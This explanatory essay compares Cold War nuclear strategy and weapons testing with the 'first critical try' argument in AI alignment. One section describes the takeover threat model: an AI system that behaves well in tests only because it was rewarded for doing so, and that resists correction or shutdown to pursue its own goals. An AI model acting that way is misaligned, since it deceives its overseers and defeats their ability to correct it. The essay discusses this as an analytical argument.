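# Untested nuclear war and the "first critical try" in AI alignment

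## Nuclear strategy and AI alignment as problems without a rehearsal

Nuclear strategy deals with how many nuclear weapons a state should own, where it should keep them and what it should threaten to do with them. Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the effort to give AI systems goals and behaviour that their developers intend and that are safe for people. The two fields have almost no technical content in common, but both lack evidence from the kind of event they have to prepare for. American strategists in the 1950s had to plan for a war between two nuclear powers, which nobody had fought and nobody could stage as an exercise. Some AI researchers now argue that alignment has to work the first time an AI system could overpower humanity, because nobody could correct a failure afterwards. They call that occasion the "first critical try".

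### The defense intellectuals

The defense intellectuals were civilian analysts who shaped US nuclear strategy from the late 1940s on. Many worked at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, RAND began with General Henry "Hap" Arnold of the Army Air Forces, who worried that scientists working on the war effort would return to universities and industry when the war ended. Arnold pledged ten million dollars of leftover research money to a group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, and in 1948 the group became an independent nonprofit.

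Those wartime scientists had worked from records of repeated operations. In the spring of 1941, British aircraft were damaging few German submarines. Crews set their depth charges to explode at a hundred feet, assuming that a U-boat would spot the aircraft two minutes ahead and dive that far. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett and his colleagues studied the combat data and found that the assumption was right on average. But a submarine at a hundred feet was too well hidden to hit, while one that spotted the aircraft late was only about twenty-five feet down and still easy to locate. Blackett's group recommended the shallower setting, and results improved so much that captured German crews suspected a new explosive. The analysis depended on data from many attacks. RAND's analysts adopted the technique, but they had no such data for nuclear war.

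Bernard Brodie was the first of the nuclear strategists. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* describes a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale who stopped working on sea power within days of Hiroshima to start a book on the new weapon. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, his best-known essay from that book, argued that the chief purpose of armed forces, until then to win wars, must now be to avert them. Schelling (1979), in *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND*, ranked him first among the founders of a new academic profession. Thomas Schelling, an economist who treated threats and crises as a kind of bargaining, was himself a leading figure in that profession. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, estimated the likely consequences of a nuclear war, looked for ways to improve survival, and defended abstract reasoning about the subject. His *On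 Thermonuclear War* (1960) proposed that a country could win such a war.

Albert Wohlstetter led RAND's studies of bomber bases. Alain Enthoven brought RAND's approach into government in the 1960s, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put him in charge of a new Systems Analysis Office. Enthoven told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the military had previously set its requirements without regard to money, while the comptroller oversaw spending and stayed out of requirements. His civilian analysts examined both. Their analysis worked well on things that could be counted. Official comparisons credited the Soviet Union with about 175 divisions from an army of about two million, and the United States with 16 divisions from an army half that size. Enthoven's analysts counted men, guns and tanks instead of divisions, and found that NATO and the Warsaw Pact had roughly equal numbers of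 soldiers in central Europe.

The question of where to base the bombers was partly of that sort. In 1953 and 1954 Wohlstetter's team reported that the Strategic Air Command, the US nuclear bomber force, depended on relatively few, unprotected overseas bases, which a Soviet surprise attack could destroy. The United States therefore needed a "second-strike capability", a force that could survive an attack and still strike back. Enthoven, a protégé of Wohlstetter, credits him with the whole idea of survival, second strike and deterrence in a commentary for Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta. That credit is too generous, since Brodie had already written in 1946 that the first step in American security was to guarantee retaliation in kind. Wohlstetter added a detailed case that this guarantee would be hard to achieve.

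He put that case to a wider audience in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1958), which the same collection reprints. The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that each bomber, even in a strong shelter, would have about one chance in a million of surviving the opening attack. The number of weapons therefore mattered less than the number that would get through, and he listed six hurdles for any retaliating force:

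1. operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission;
5. get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
6. destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

If a hypothetical bomber had an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, its chance of completing its mission would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and an enemy would plan the attack so that they were not.

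Deciding what to threaten was harder still. In the 1950s the declared American policy was "massive retaliation", which meant answering even a non-nuclear Soviet attack on America's European allies with an all-out nuclear attack. Wohlstetter agreed with critics who thought that nobody would believe this threat once Soviet bombs could reach American cities. Weapons tests could not settle the dispute, because it was about what governments would believe and do.

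### What Hiroshima and Nagasaki left open

The planners had some evidence to work from, because analysts could study what a single atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima and to Nagasaki in August 1945. Brodie quoted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who pointed out that the United States had used the weapon against "an essentially defeated enemy" and that any next use might be by the thousands. Oppenheimer concluded that the bomb was a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker did not need to fear retaliation. The 1945 bombings offered no evidence about that condition, because Japan had no atomic bomb to retaliate with.

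Nuclear weapons soon became far more powerful than the bombs used in 1945. Brodie (1957), in *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War*, recalled that cautious commentators in 1945 had expected the bomb to stay scarce, expensive, bulky and about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. All of these predictions were wrong. The Mike shot of November 1952, an American test of a hydrogen device, produced a fireball about three and a half miles across, compared with a sixth of a mile for a bomb of 20 kilotons (the explosive force of 20,000 tons of TNT), roughly the size of the Nagasaki bomb. The people who relied most closely on the only available case had made the worst forecasts. Brodie argued that earlier strategists could learn from campaigns as far back as antiquity because methods of war had changed slowly, but that even the rifle and the tank now had to be proven again, since nobody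 had used them in a nuclear war.

Analysts could not test a nuclear war, so they calculated its effects. In the winter of 1951–52, months before anyone had exploded a hydrogen bomb, Brodie and three RAND colleagues laid circles over maps to show the reach of blast, heat and radiation. According to American Heritage, they calculated that 55 bombs of twenty megatons (million tons of TNT) each would wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Attacks meant to hit industry and spare civilians would still kill ten or eleven million. One of the four, Jim Lipp, estimated that battlefield use in Western Europe would kill nearly two million people in the best case. He left the project after three weeks.

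The circles were based on physics, but Brodie's strategic proposals had much less support. He thought that the United States might spare Soviet cities at first and use the threat to them as bargaining power once a war had begun, which was a guess about how a government would behave under nuclear attack. He later changed his mind twice about whether armies could usefully fight with battlefield nuclear weapons.

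Blackett, who had corrected the depth charges, judged it unlikely in a 1956 book that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Engineers were about to do so, and Wohlstetter noted that the mistake undid much of Blackett's optimism about the nuclear balance. Secrecy explains this error better than the lack of a war does. Still, nothing in 1956 could expose a bad assumption the way the next week's attacks would have in 1941.

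The lack of experience has continued since the Cold War. Prager and Kaptanoglu (2022) write in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that everyone is an armchair general on nuclear war, and that nobody can determine its exact human consequences, even from well-understood causes such as blast and fire. In a dissertation on the civilian strategists, Szalai calls nuclear war a "non-event" and considers claims about its laws highly problematic.

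### How developers train and test an AI model

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models. Such a model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Nobody writes the rules for doing this. Developers start with random parameters and train the model on an enormous amount of text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the one that actually came next more likely. The algorithm does this by lowering the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, which is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

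Further training shapes the model's behavior. People or other models score its answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do the same with tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that must run correctly. Many models also learn to use tools to browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Testers measure an AI model's ability with questions that have known answers, and they try to provoke harmful replies. They place the model in a closed-off computing environment, give it a task, and watch whether it breaks the rules or shows a dangerous skill such as hacking. Some researchers also examine the model's internal computations. All of these methods except the last provide evidence about how a model behaved in conditions that the testers arranged.

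Alignment is harder to observe than ability. One model may behave well in a test because it has the goals its developers wanted, and another only because good behaviour earned high scores in training. The two can give identical answers as long as conditions stay the same.

The fear of a takeover starts from this gap. Suppose developers build a system that is better than people at planning, persuasion, programming and science, and its goals differ from the developers' goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so the system would have a reason to resist correction, and with enough ability it might succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of this argument, use "Before" for the period before AI systems could kill everyone and "After" for the period that follows. In *A Closer Look at Before and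 After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that developers must align a system Before and that the alignment must then hold After. Sceptics can dispute whether AI will reach such ability, whether training leaves a model with stable goals of its own, and whether people would miss the warning signs.

### The two problems side by side

In matching form, the two problems look like this:

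| | Nuclear war | Alignment of a powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Action with catastrophic stakes | Staking a country's survival on a plan for deterring or fighting another nuclear power | Running a system that could disempower humanity if it tried |
| Earlier instance | None; in 1945 only one side had the bomb | None; no earlier system had that ability |
| Available tests | Warheads, missiles and bases, one at a time; exercises without a real attack | Weaker systems; staged situations with no real chance of a takeover |
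| What stays untested | Two governments and all their forces acting at once, under attack | The system's conduct when the chance is real |

Few published works draw this parallel between nuclear strategy and AI alignment, which is an inference from two separate literatures. Yudkowsky and Soares use a different precedent in their supplement, the designers of space probes, who also cannot test their work in the environment where it has to succeed.

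The third row obscures a difference in what the tests leave out. A nuclear test uses the same kind of warhead as a war would, but without everything that would surround it in a war. In 1946, as the US Navy prepared to expose some 97 ships to atomic explosions, Brodie thought the exercise would help show how far apart ships should sail. He did not think it would help show whether navies had a future, because a country that had lost its cities and factories might have little use for a fleet. An AI tester can examine the whole system, but that system is weaker than the one people fear.

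### Three separate questions

The later sections address three easily confused questions in turn: whether anyone can carry out a full test, whether people can survive a failure, and whether evidence short of a full test is good enough.

For both nuclear war and AI, the event itself would be a full test. Yudkowsky and Soares say that running an AI until it has a real opportunity to betray its makers would be an empirical test of the makers' theories. The practical question is whether anyone can learn the result without suffering the full consequences.

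Whether people can recover from a failure is a separate question from whether they can rehearse. Engineers cannot test a space probe at its destination, but if it fails they can build another. Nuclear war fell somewhere between this case and an unrecoverable failure. RAND's estimates of Soviet deaths ranged from ten million to 35 million depending on the targets, and Kahn's work assumed that preparation could change the number of survivors, but Brodie came to regard an exchange of hydrogen bombs as national suicide. In the AI case, irreversibility is part of the definition, because a failure that people could correct would not count as a failure of the first critical try. A critic therefore does better to ask whether such an occasion will arise than to argue that people would recover from it.

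Neither answer settles whether weaker evidence is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt when they have robust tools and strong predictive theories, but argue that AI researchers have neither. The nuclear case suggests that the answer can differ for different parts of a problem. RAND's physicists could estimate the reach of an untested bomb because they had a good theory of explosions, but nobody had an equally good theory of what two frightened governments would do. AI developers understand the training algorithm in full mathematical detail, but this does not yet give them a theory of what goals the trained system has.

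## What nuclear weapons tests could show about a nuclear war

*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) counts more than a thousand American nuclear tests. Planners could also learn from decades of missile flights and alert exercises. None of these tested a whole nuclear war, and how much each could reveal about one depends on which parts of a war it included.

A component test checks one part of a system, such as a warhead or a guidance unit, on its own. An integral test checks the whole system under the conditions of real use. In a rehearsal, everyone who would take part in the event runs through all of it, with the worst consequences removed. The labels depend on the system being considered. Launching a single missile can be an integral test of that missile but only a component test of an attack by several hundred.

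### Warheads, missiles and crews

Most of the explosions were component tests, in which engineers set off a warhead or an experimental device without a missile. The armed forces mainly wanted to know what a weapon would do to targets in the Soviet Union, so research concentrated on air blast, cratering and ground shock. Scouras considers knowledge of these effects relatively good.

Tests provided much less evidence about the strongest targets. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) examined what it would take to destroy American missile silos, the underground concrete shafts that housed intercontinental missiles. Analysts thought a silo could withstand a shock wave of up to 2,000 pounds per square inch above normal air pressure. But the superpowers had stopped testing in the atmosphere in the early 1960s, when the hardest targets of interest were only about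 a tenth as strong. They had few measurements above 200 pounds per square inch and fewer still above 500, and the results varied enormously. Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so engineers estimated its strength from structural theory and from scale models tested with chemical explosives.

Flight tests checked the missiles that would carry the warheads. The Air Force picked a missile at random from the operational force and had its crew bring it to alert in its own silo. If the crew could not, the missile counted as a failure. Otherwise technicians moved it to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and replaced its warheads with instruments that radioed back measurements. A randomly chosen crew then fired it at Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. Engineers spent months analysing the data and learned far more from each flight than whether the missile had worked.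 But a missile often cost more than ten million dollars, and Bunn and Tsipis report only 25 to 30 flights when a new type entered service, followed by five to ten a year.

According to the U.S. Navy, the United States has tested an operational ballistic missile with a live nuclear warhead only once. On 6 May 1962, in a test code-named Frigate Bird, the submerged submarine USS Ethan Allen fired a Polaris A-1 missile from the ordinary stockpile. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Dominic* reports that the missile flew 1,020 nautical miles and its warhead exploded at 11,000 feet with a yield of 600 kilotons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* calls the shot a complete operational test.

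Frigate Bird was a nearly complete test of a single Polaris missile. But the launch was due on 5 May, and according to BNTVA's *Operation Frigate Bird*, an account from a British association of test veterans, communication problems and bad weather delayed it by a day. A country could not postpone a retaliatory strike in this way. One veteran remembered the warhead arriving within two miles of its target. An error of two miles would make little difference to an attack on a city, but Bunn and Tsipis calculate that a warhead of about this size would have to explode within roughly 300 metres of a silo to destroy the missile inside. The shot was therefore much better evidence about whether Polaris could retaliate against cities than about whether any missile could disarm an enemy.

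Alert exercises come closest to rehearsing a nuclear war, because they involve the people who would pass on and carry out the orders. Bunn and Tsipis point out that a large strike on silos would need the timely cooperation of several hundred people, whose behaviour would be unpredictable. But in an exercise, those people know that they are not about to start a nuclear war. A more realistic exercise is also riskier, since the other side may mistake it for a real attack. Historians still dispute how close this came to happening during Able Archer 83, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983. One article found the episode less frightening than many had claimed, but Nate Jones of the National Security Archive replied that many of the Soviet preparations remain secret.

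No exercise could include the enemy government making its own decisions under attack, so planners had to rely on war games and models for that part.

### What the explosions revealed

At a 1942 seminar in Berkeley chaired by Oppenheimer, physicists discussed whether an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. If the reaction spread through the atmosphere, it would kill every air-breathing creature on Earth. They had to answer the question by theory before the first explosion, because a test could itself have caused the disaster. Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a colleague calculated that such a reaction was virtually impossible, and Scouras writes that these calculations justified going ahead with the first test in 1945. Theory was enough in this case, but the question was a narrow one about the physics of a single reaction.

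Theory did worse with the hydrogen bomb. On 1 March 1954 American scientists exploded a device at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. They had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons and got about 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to absorb neutrons and produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as nearly inert. In fact the very fast neutrons inside the explosion broke up lithium-7 as well:

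lithium-7 + fast neutron → tritium + helium-4 + slower neutron

This reaction supplied tritium that nobody had allowed for. The resulting larger explosion spread radioactive fallout over inhabited atolls and over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that year. Scouras notes that nobody had anticipated fallout as a significant consequence of the earlier bombings of Japan, either.

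Yields could also be lower than predicted. Bunn and Tsipis describe the warhead for the Mark 12A, a re-entry vehicle (the shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere) on the Minuteman III missile. American designers had decades of experience with thermonuclear weapons by then, but in its first three tests the warhead yielded considerably less than they had predicted. They modified it, and it reached full yield in the fourth. Each error, here and in Bravo, lay within a single device, so a component test was enough to reveal it, although Bravo's fallout harmed people downwind.

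In the Starfish Prime test on 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a warhead of about 1.4 megatons some 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Scientists knew that a nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a brief burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment, but this pulse was much larger than they expected. It put out street lights in Hawaii, well over a thousand kilometres away. The explosion also added electrons to the Van Allen belts, the zones of radiation around the Earth, and these electrons gradually ruined satellites in low orbit.

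A treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space the following year. The timing was partly luck. If the treaty had come two years earlier, American planners might have gone through the rest of the Cold War seriously underestimating the pulse, with no experiment to correct them. After the ban, researchers had to study the pulse with models. Scouras writes that nobody knows whether a nuclear attack would cause minor electrical disturbances or the collapse of the whole electric grid.

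### Effects that one explosion cannot produce

Some effects appear only when many weapons explode close together, or when they explode over cities. More tests of the usual kind would not have revealed them.

Bunn and Tsipis describe an effect that analysts call "fratricide", in which one attacking warhead destroys another. An attacker who wants to be sure of destroying a silo has to send at least two warheads. If both arrive together, radiation from the first explosion disables the second warhead. If the second arrives a little later, it meets a fireball, violent winds and thousands of tons of debris. It would be travelling at about six kilometres a second, so hitting a particle of a few grams would probably destroy it. The largest particles take up to 20 minutes to fall back to the ground. But if the attacker waits that long, the defender can launch the missiles that survived the first wave,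 because a rising missile moves slowly enough to pass through the dust. Physicists could work out each of these steps, but nobody had ever tested them together, and Bunn and Tsipis offer only order-of-magnitude estimates.

Fire was a different case, since there was plenty of evidence from the fires in Hiroshima and from those that conventional bombing had started in Hamburg and Tokyo. Yet for decades American planners counted only blast when they calculated the damage to a target. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the political scientist Lynn Eden traces this omission to the Second World War, when the Army Air Forces had committed to precision bombing of industrial targets with high explosives and recruited engineers who knew how blast damages buildings. After the war, funding and expertise remained focused on blast, so the planners' manuals had a reliable method for predicting blast damage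 but none for fire damage. Officials concluded that fire was too unpredictable to include, which gave them little reason to pay for research that might have made it predictable. Eden argues that large nuclear weapons would start mass fires over a much larger area than blast would destroy, and that physicists could have estimated this well enough for planning.

Scouras puts more of the blame on the physics. He lists fire among the effects that are inherently hard to predict, and says the Defense Nuclear Agency tried hard to model it, but the work has only recently begun to look promising. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an organisation is likely to neglect what it finds difficult. But the difficulty does not justify leaving fire out of the calculation, because that amounted to assuming fire would do no damage, which everyone involved knew was false.

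The neglect of fire also helps to explain why the possible effect on climate was recognized so late. Tests took place on atolls, in deserts and underground, so they did not produce the smoke of a burning city. In 1983, almost four decades after Hiroshima, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated how much would burn in a large nuclear war, how much soot would rise into the atmosphere, how long it would stay there and how much sunlight it would block. They found that exchanges of several thousand megatons could cause what they called a "nuclear winter", with temperatures on land falling to between −15 and −25 °C.

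Their model represented the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without winds to move the smoke or oceans to warm the land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that included both. They found much milder cooling, closer to autumn than to winter. Turco's group revised its own estimate in 1990 to an average midsummer cooling of 10 to 20 degrees on land at northern mid-latitudes. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a newer model in which sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it above the rain, and the cooling lasted for years.

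Better models could correct the treatment of the atmosphere but could not determine how much soot several hundred burning cities would produce, which researchers still have to estimate. Scouras reports that predictions of nuclear winter have not won acceptance because of disputes over such inputs, the physics, and the possible anti-nuclear bias of some researchers. He writes that the US Department of Defense does not consider nuclear winter in its planning at all, just as fire was left out earlier.

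People have also exaggerated untested effects. Scouras reviews several mechanisms that once seemed able to cause human extinction: ignition of the atmosphere, worldwide fallout, destruction of the ozone layer and nuclear winter. He thinks none of them would. Still, he concludes that analysts can give only a lower bound for the consequences of a nuclear war, because so many known effects have no reliable estimate.

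### When a test resembles use

Even a successful integral test shows only that the weapon worked under the conditions of the test. The difference between those conditions and the ones in which a weapon must work is called the test-to-use gap. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made this gap a central theme of his history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990).

According to MacKenzie, engineers estimate a missile's accuracy by combining measurements from test flights with models of the missile and assumptions about which errors would carry over to other flights. Before anyone can apply the estimate to a war, somebody has to judge that the test and the war are alike in the ways that matter. Only use in war could settle whether they are, because the same question arises about any further test. MacKenzie argues that performance figures depend on such judgments of similarity, which critics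 with enough knowledge and motivation can always challenge. He does not conclude that missile accuracy is a fiction, or that any opinion about it is as good as another.

Many people also had a motive to doubt missile accuracy. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, quotes MacKenzie's observation that people used these doubts to argue for manned bombers, larger warheads, radio guidance and cancelling the new MX missile. MacKenzie also found that confidence did not simply rise with knowledge. The people who produced the accuracy figures were well aware of the uncertainties, officials who relied on the figures were more confident, and outsiders opposed to the programme were the most sceptical.

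The best-known dispute of this kind was about the direction of test flights. American crews test-fired their missiles west across the Pacific, and Soviet crews test-fired theirs east towards Kamchatka. In a war, both would fire north over the pole. Andrew and Alexander Cockburn argued in *The Myth of Missile Accuracy* (1980), an article in The New York Review of Books, that this difference undermined both sides' claims of accuracy.

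The objection depends on how a missile steers. While the engines burn, its instruments measure the forces on it but not gravity, just as an instrument in a falling lift would register nothing. The guidance computer therefore needs a map of the Earth's gravity along the route. After the engines stop, the warhead falls freely and nothing can correct its course. Some errors scatter the warheads at random around an average point of impact. Engineers describe this scatter by the circular error probable, the radius of the circle around that point in which half the warheads land. Other errors move the average point away from the target, by a distance called the bias.

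The physicist Richard Garwin, a former presidential science adviser, told the Cockburns that the bias changed whenever engineers fired a new model, or an old one over a slightly different range, and that nobody had ever calculated the change beforehand. Engineers removed the bias by adjusting the instruments and firing again, which they could not do on the polar route. "The first shot is presumptively the only shot," the Cockburns wrote. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had told a Senate subcommittee that test flights were of little help in predicting accuracy against the Soviet Union, and that neither side could therefore have high confidence in a first strike.

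The missile community disagreed. Colonel Alan MacLaren, who worked in the Pentagon office for strategic systems, replied that gravity and the atmosphere were "unimportant if we have done our homework right". Satellites had measured the gravity field, and engineers could calculate its effects on a route without flying it.

The reply on gravity is fairly strong. Bunn and Tsipis, who were sceptical of a first strike, estimate that the gravity model causes an error of several tens of metres, and calculate that a bias below about 100 metres has essentially no effect on an attack against silos. They think testing and analysis should be able to remove the most important biases in the guidance system itself.

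The reply is weaker on weather. The Cockburns cite a calculation in which a jet stream of 180 knots pushes a warhead 1,065 feet (about 325 metres) off target, far enough for a silo to survive a half-megaton warhead. An attacker with a good forecast could correct for the wind, but if the forecast were wrong, all the warheads aimed at that area would miss in the same direction. The air over the test lagoon at Kwajalein is among the calmest in the world. Most Soviet test flights were also shorter than many wartime routes would have been, at 6,500 kilometres rather than close to 10,000.

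Bunn and Tsipis estimated how much such differences would matter. They imagined a Soviet attack with two warheads of 550 kilotons on each American silo. If half the warheads landed within 250 metres of the target and every missile worked, one warhead would have a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo. With a more plausible reliability of 75 per cent, the chance falls to 0.75 × 0.63, or about 47 per cent, and two independent warheads together have a 72 per cent chance. They then changed one assumption at a time to the attacker's disadvantage:

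| What turns out worse for the attacker | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| Accuracy 10 per cent poorer | 66% |
| Reliability 10 per cent lower | 67% |
| Effective explosive power 25 per cent lower | 66% |
| Silos 20 per cent harder | 68% |
| Fratricide weakens the second wave | 65% |
| All five together | 45% |

None of these changes is dramatic by itself, but together they leave more than half of the missiles intact. The two analysts estimated the sizes of the changes, some of them for effects that nobody had tested, so the 45 per cent is a plausible bad case and not a measurement. It was still enough for their argument that Soviet leaders could not count on destroying much more than half of the American land-based force, and that a government would not risk its own survival on such odds. The test-to-use gap thus made a first strike less attractive, but it mattered much less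 for a country that only needed to be able to destroy cities in return.

Tests can also become less like real use over time, as *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) found in American efforts to shoot down missiles in flight. The testers knew when the target would come, from where, and what it would look like. The target carried a beacon or a satellite-navigation device because no suitable radar could follow the early part of its flight, and the decoys looked very different from the warhead to the interceptor's infrared sensor. Even so, only one of the first three attempts, in 1999 and 2000, succeeded. A cooling system failed in one of the others, and in the third the interceptor did not separate from its rocket. Integral tests are good at finding such faults, but these tests did not show whether the system could pick out a warhead among realistic decoys.

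Supporters argued that the only way to test such a large system realistically was to build it, and the administration of George W. Bush began to deploy it in 2002. Spinardi concludes that deployment instead made the tests less demanding. They now had to convince Congress and the public that an existing system worked, so officials became more afraid of failures.

### Twenty clean tests and three hundred missiles

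Suppose a type of missile passes 20 flight tests without a failure. If each flight independently has the same chance *p* of failing, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.14. The tests therefore put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 14 per cent on the failure rate. At any higher rate, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of 20 successes in a row.

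Thirty flights without a failure, the top of the range that Bunn and Tsipis give for a new American missile, would lower the upper bound on its failure rate only to about 9.5 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent would take 299 flights without a failure and cost about three billion dollars, if each missile costs ten million. The single success of Frigate Bird leaves a bound of 95 per cent. Engineers know more than these bounds reflect, because they also have ground tests and detailed measurements from each flight. But if wartime launches do not resemble the tests, the bound does not apply to them, and even 299 successes may be weak evidence of how the missile would perform.

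The average failure rate also leaves out how the failures are distributed. If each of 300 missiles independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing, 30 will fail on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 (the square root of 300 × 0.1 × 0.9). The chance that 60 or more fail is less than one in a million, so a commander who needs 200 working missiles can be almost certain of having them.

Suppose instead that the missiles are perfect except for a 10 per cent chance that one shared fault disables all of them. The average is still 30 failures, but nine times out of ten every missile works, and otherwise none does. The standard deviation is 90. This is a common-mode failure, and buying more missiles of the same kind gives no protection against it. Bunn and Tsipis make the same point about bias. If errors are random, an attack with 2,000 warheads amounts to 2,000 independent trials and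 the average is very predictable, but for any warheads that share an error completely, the attack is "only a single trial".

If the fault would appear on every flight, a single successful test rules it out. But tests can't detect a fault that appears only in wartime conditions, so the chance of such a fault is still 10 per cent after any number of successes.

Real shared faults are seldom so absolute. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force management official whose memoir the Cockburns quote, recalled a meeting in January 1967 about the Minuteman II. The general in charge had been told when he took over that the programme had no problems. He now admitted that about 40 per cent of the new missiles were out of action, and the cause turned out to be failures in their guidance systems. The Air Force could discover this in peacetime because the missiles were already failing. It would have had no such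 warning of a fault that appeared only on a polar flight or near a nuclear explosion.

One protection is to rely on several different kinds of weapon. If the 300 missiles were of three types, 100 of each, and each type had its own independent 10 per cent chance of a disabling fault, the average would again be 30 failures, but the chance of losing all 300 would fall from one in ten to one in a thousand. The United States had this variety in its bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. But all three depended on someone deciding to retaliate and getting the order through, the third hurdle on Wohlstetter's list. A communications fault could stop them all, and after Starfish Prime planners knew that a single high-altitude explosion might cause such a fault.

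## Models, games and scenarios in place of experience

For questions that tests could not settle, the defense intellectuals used systems analysis, which compares complete ways of doing a military job, and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on others' choices. They also ran war games, in which people play the roles of governments, and wrote scenarios, which are invented but plausible sequences of events.

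### Kahn's argument for abstraction

Kahn gave a general reason for working this way in *On Escalation* (1965, p. 134). He acknowledged the two atomic bombings of 1945 and the many nuclear threats since, but wrote that one could argue nuclear war was still so far from experience that historical analogies were of little help. Strategists therefore had to base many of their concepts on "abstract and analytical considerations". In a review for the Harvard Crimson, *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract*, Rosenblatt (1965) compared thinking about nuclear war to looking straight into the sun, and Kahn's models and metaphors to smoked glass.

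Kahn called historical reasoning difficult, not impossible, and he continued to use it. The book's subtitle is *Metaphors and Scenarios*, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books explained that the metaphors were analogies from history.

The book is best known for its "escalation ladder", a list of 44 steps from diplomatic gestures to all-out nuclear war. The Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn co-founded, has collected passages in which he calls the ladder "a methodological device" for listing a strategist's options and insists that a crisis need not reach the top. Even the ladder drew partly on experience. According to Prospect, Kahn wrote in 1960 as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable. He proposed the ladder after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 superpower standoff over Soviet missiles in Cuba, had suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step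 by step.

Other strategists found useful history on particular questions. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter examined why the United States had failed to foresee the Japanese attack of 1941. As Zarate and Sokolski's collection recounts, she found that American officials had plenty of relevant information but could not pick it out from a mass of irrelevant material, and that much of the evidence at the time supported the wrong conclusions. A government watching for a surprise nuclear attack would face the same difficulty.

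Wilson (2013), in *Military Wisdom and Nuclear Weapons*, objects to Kahn's whole approach. He thinks that military officers, who reasoned from experience, often judged nuclear weapons better than the theorists did. One of his examples is Fleetwood, an American war plan of 1948 that called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on about 70 Soviet cities. The planners, who had just fought a world war, expected the bombs to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and the Soviet army to invade Europe anyway. It was sensible to base these expectations on the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, but those campaigns became a much poorer guide once both sides had hydrogen bombs.

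### Systems analysis and the bomber bases

Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases became RAND's standard example of systems analysis. His team's main report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), started with a job, which was to destroy a fixed set of targets in the Soviet Union. It then compared four ways of doing that job:

1. move the bombers in wartime to bases close to the Soviet Union;
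2. move them to overseas bases further back;
3. keep them in the United States and refuel them in the air;
4. keep them in the United States and let them land briefly overseas to refuel.

The team worked out how four distances affected each system: those between the base and its targets, the best places to cross Soviet air defences, its sources of supply, and the places from which Soviet bombers could attack it. Earlier planners had concentrated on the distance to the targets, which favoured bases close to the enemy, but those bases were also the easiest for the enemy to reach. Refuelling in the air avoided the problem but required a large and expensive fleet of tankers. The team recommended the fourth system, because a bomber that stopped overseas only for fuel would spend little time where a Soviet attack could catch it.

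Analysts could reach this conclusion without knowing how a nuclear war would go. Suppose, with invented figures, that one force costs $10 billion and a better protected one costs $14 billion, and that both could do the same damage if nobody attacked them. If all of the protected force would survive a Soviet attack, the cheaper force is the better buy only if more than about 71 per cent of it (10/14) would survive too. The analysts only need to know whether the cheaper force's survival rate is above or below that threshold. If every reasonable estimate is well below it, the protected force is the better buy.

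The method worked because most of the inputs were ordinary facts about ranges, fuel, runways and prices. The team had to assume how many bombs the Soviet Union would send and how much warning there would be, but it could vary those assumptions and check whether the ranking changed. It did not have to predict whether Soviet leaders would attack at all, though a study of what to threaten in a crisis would have needed that kind of prediction.

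### A game of chicken

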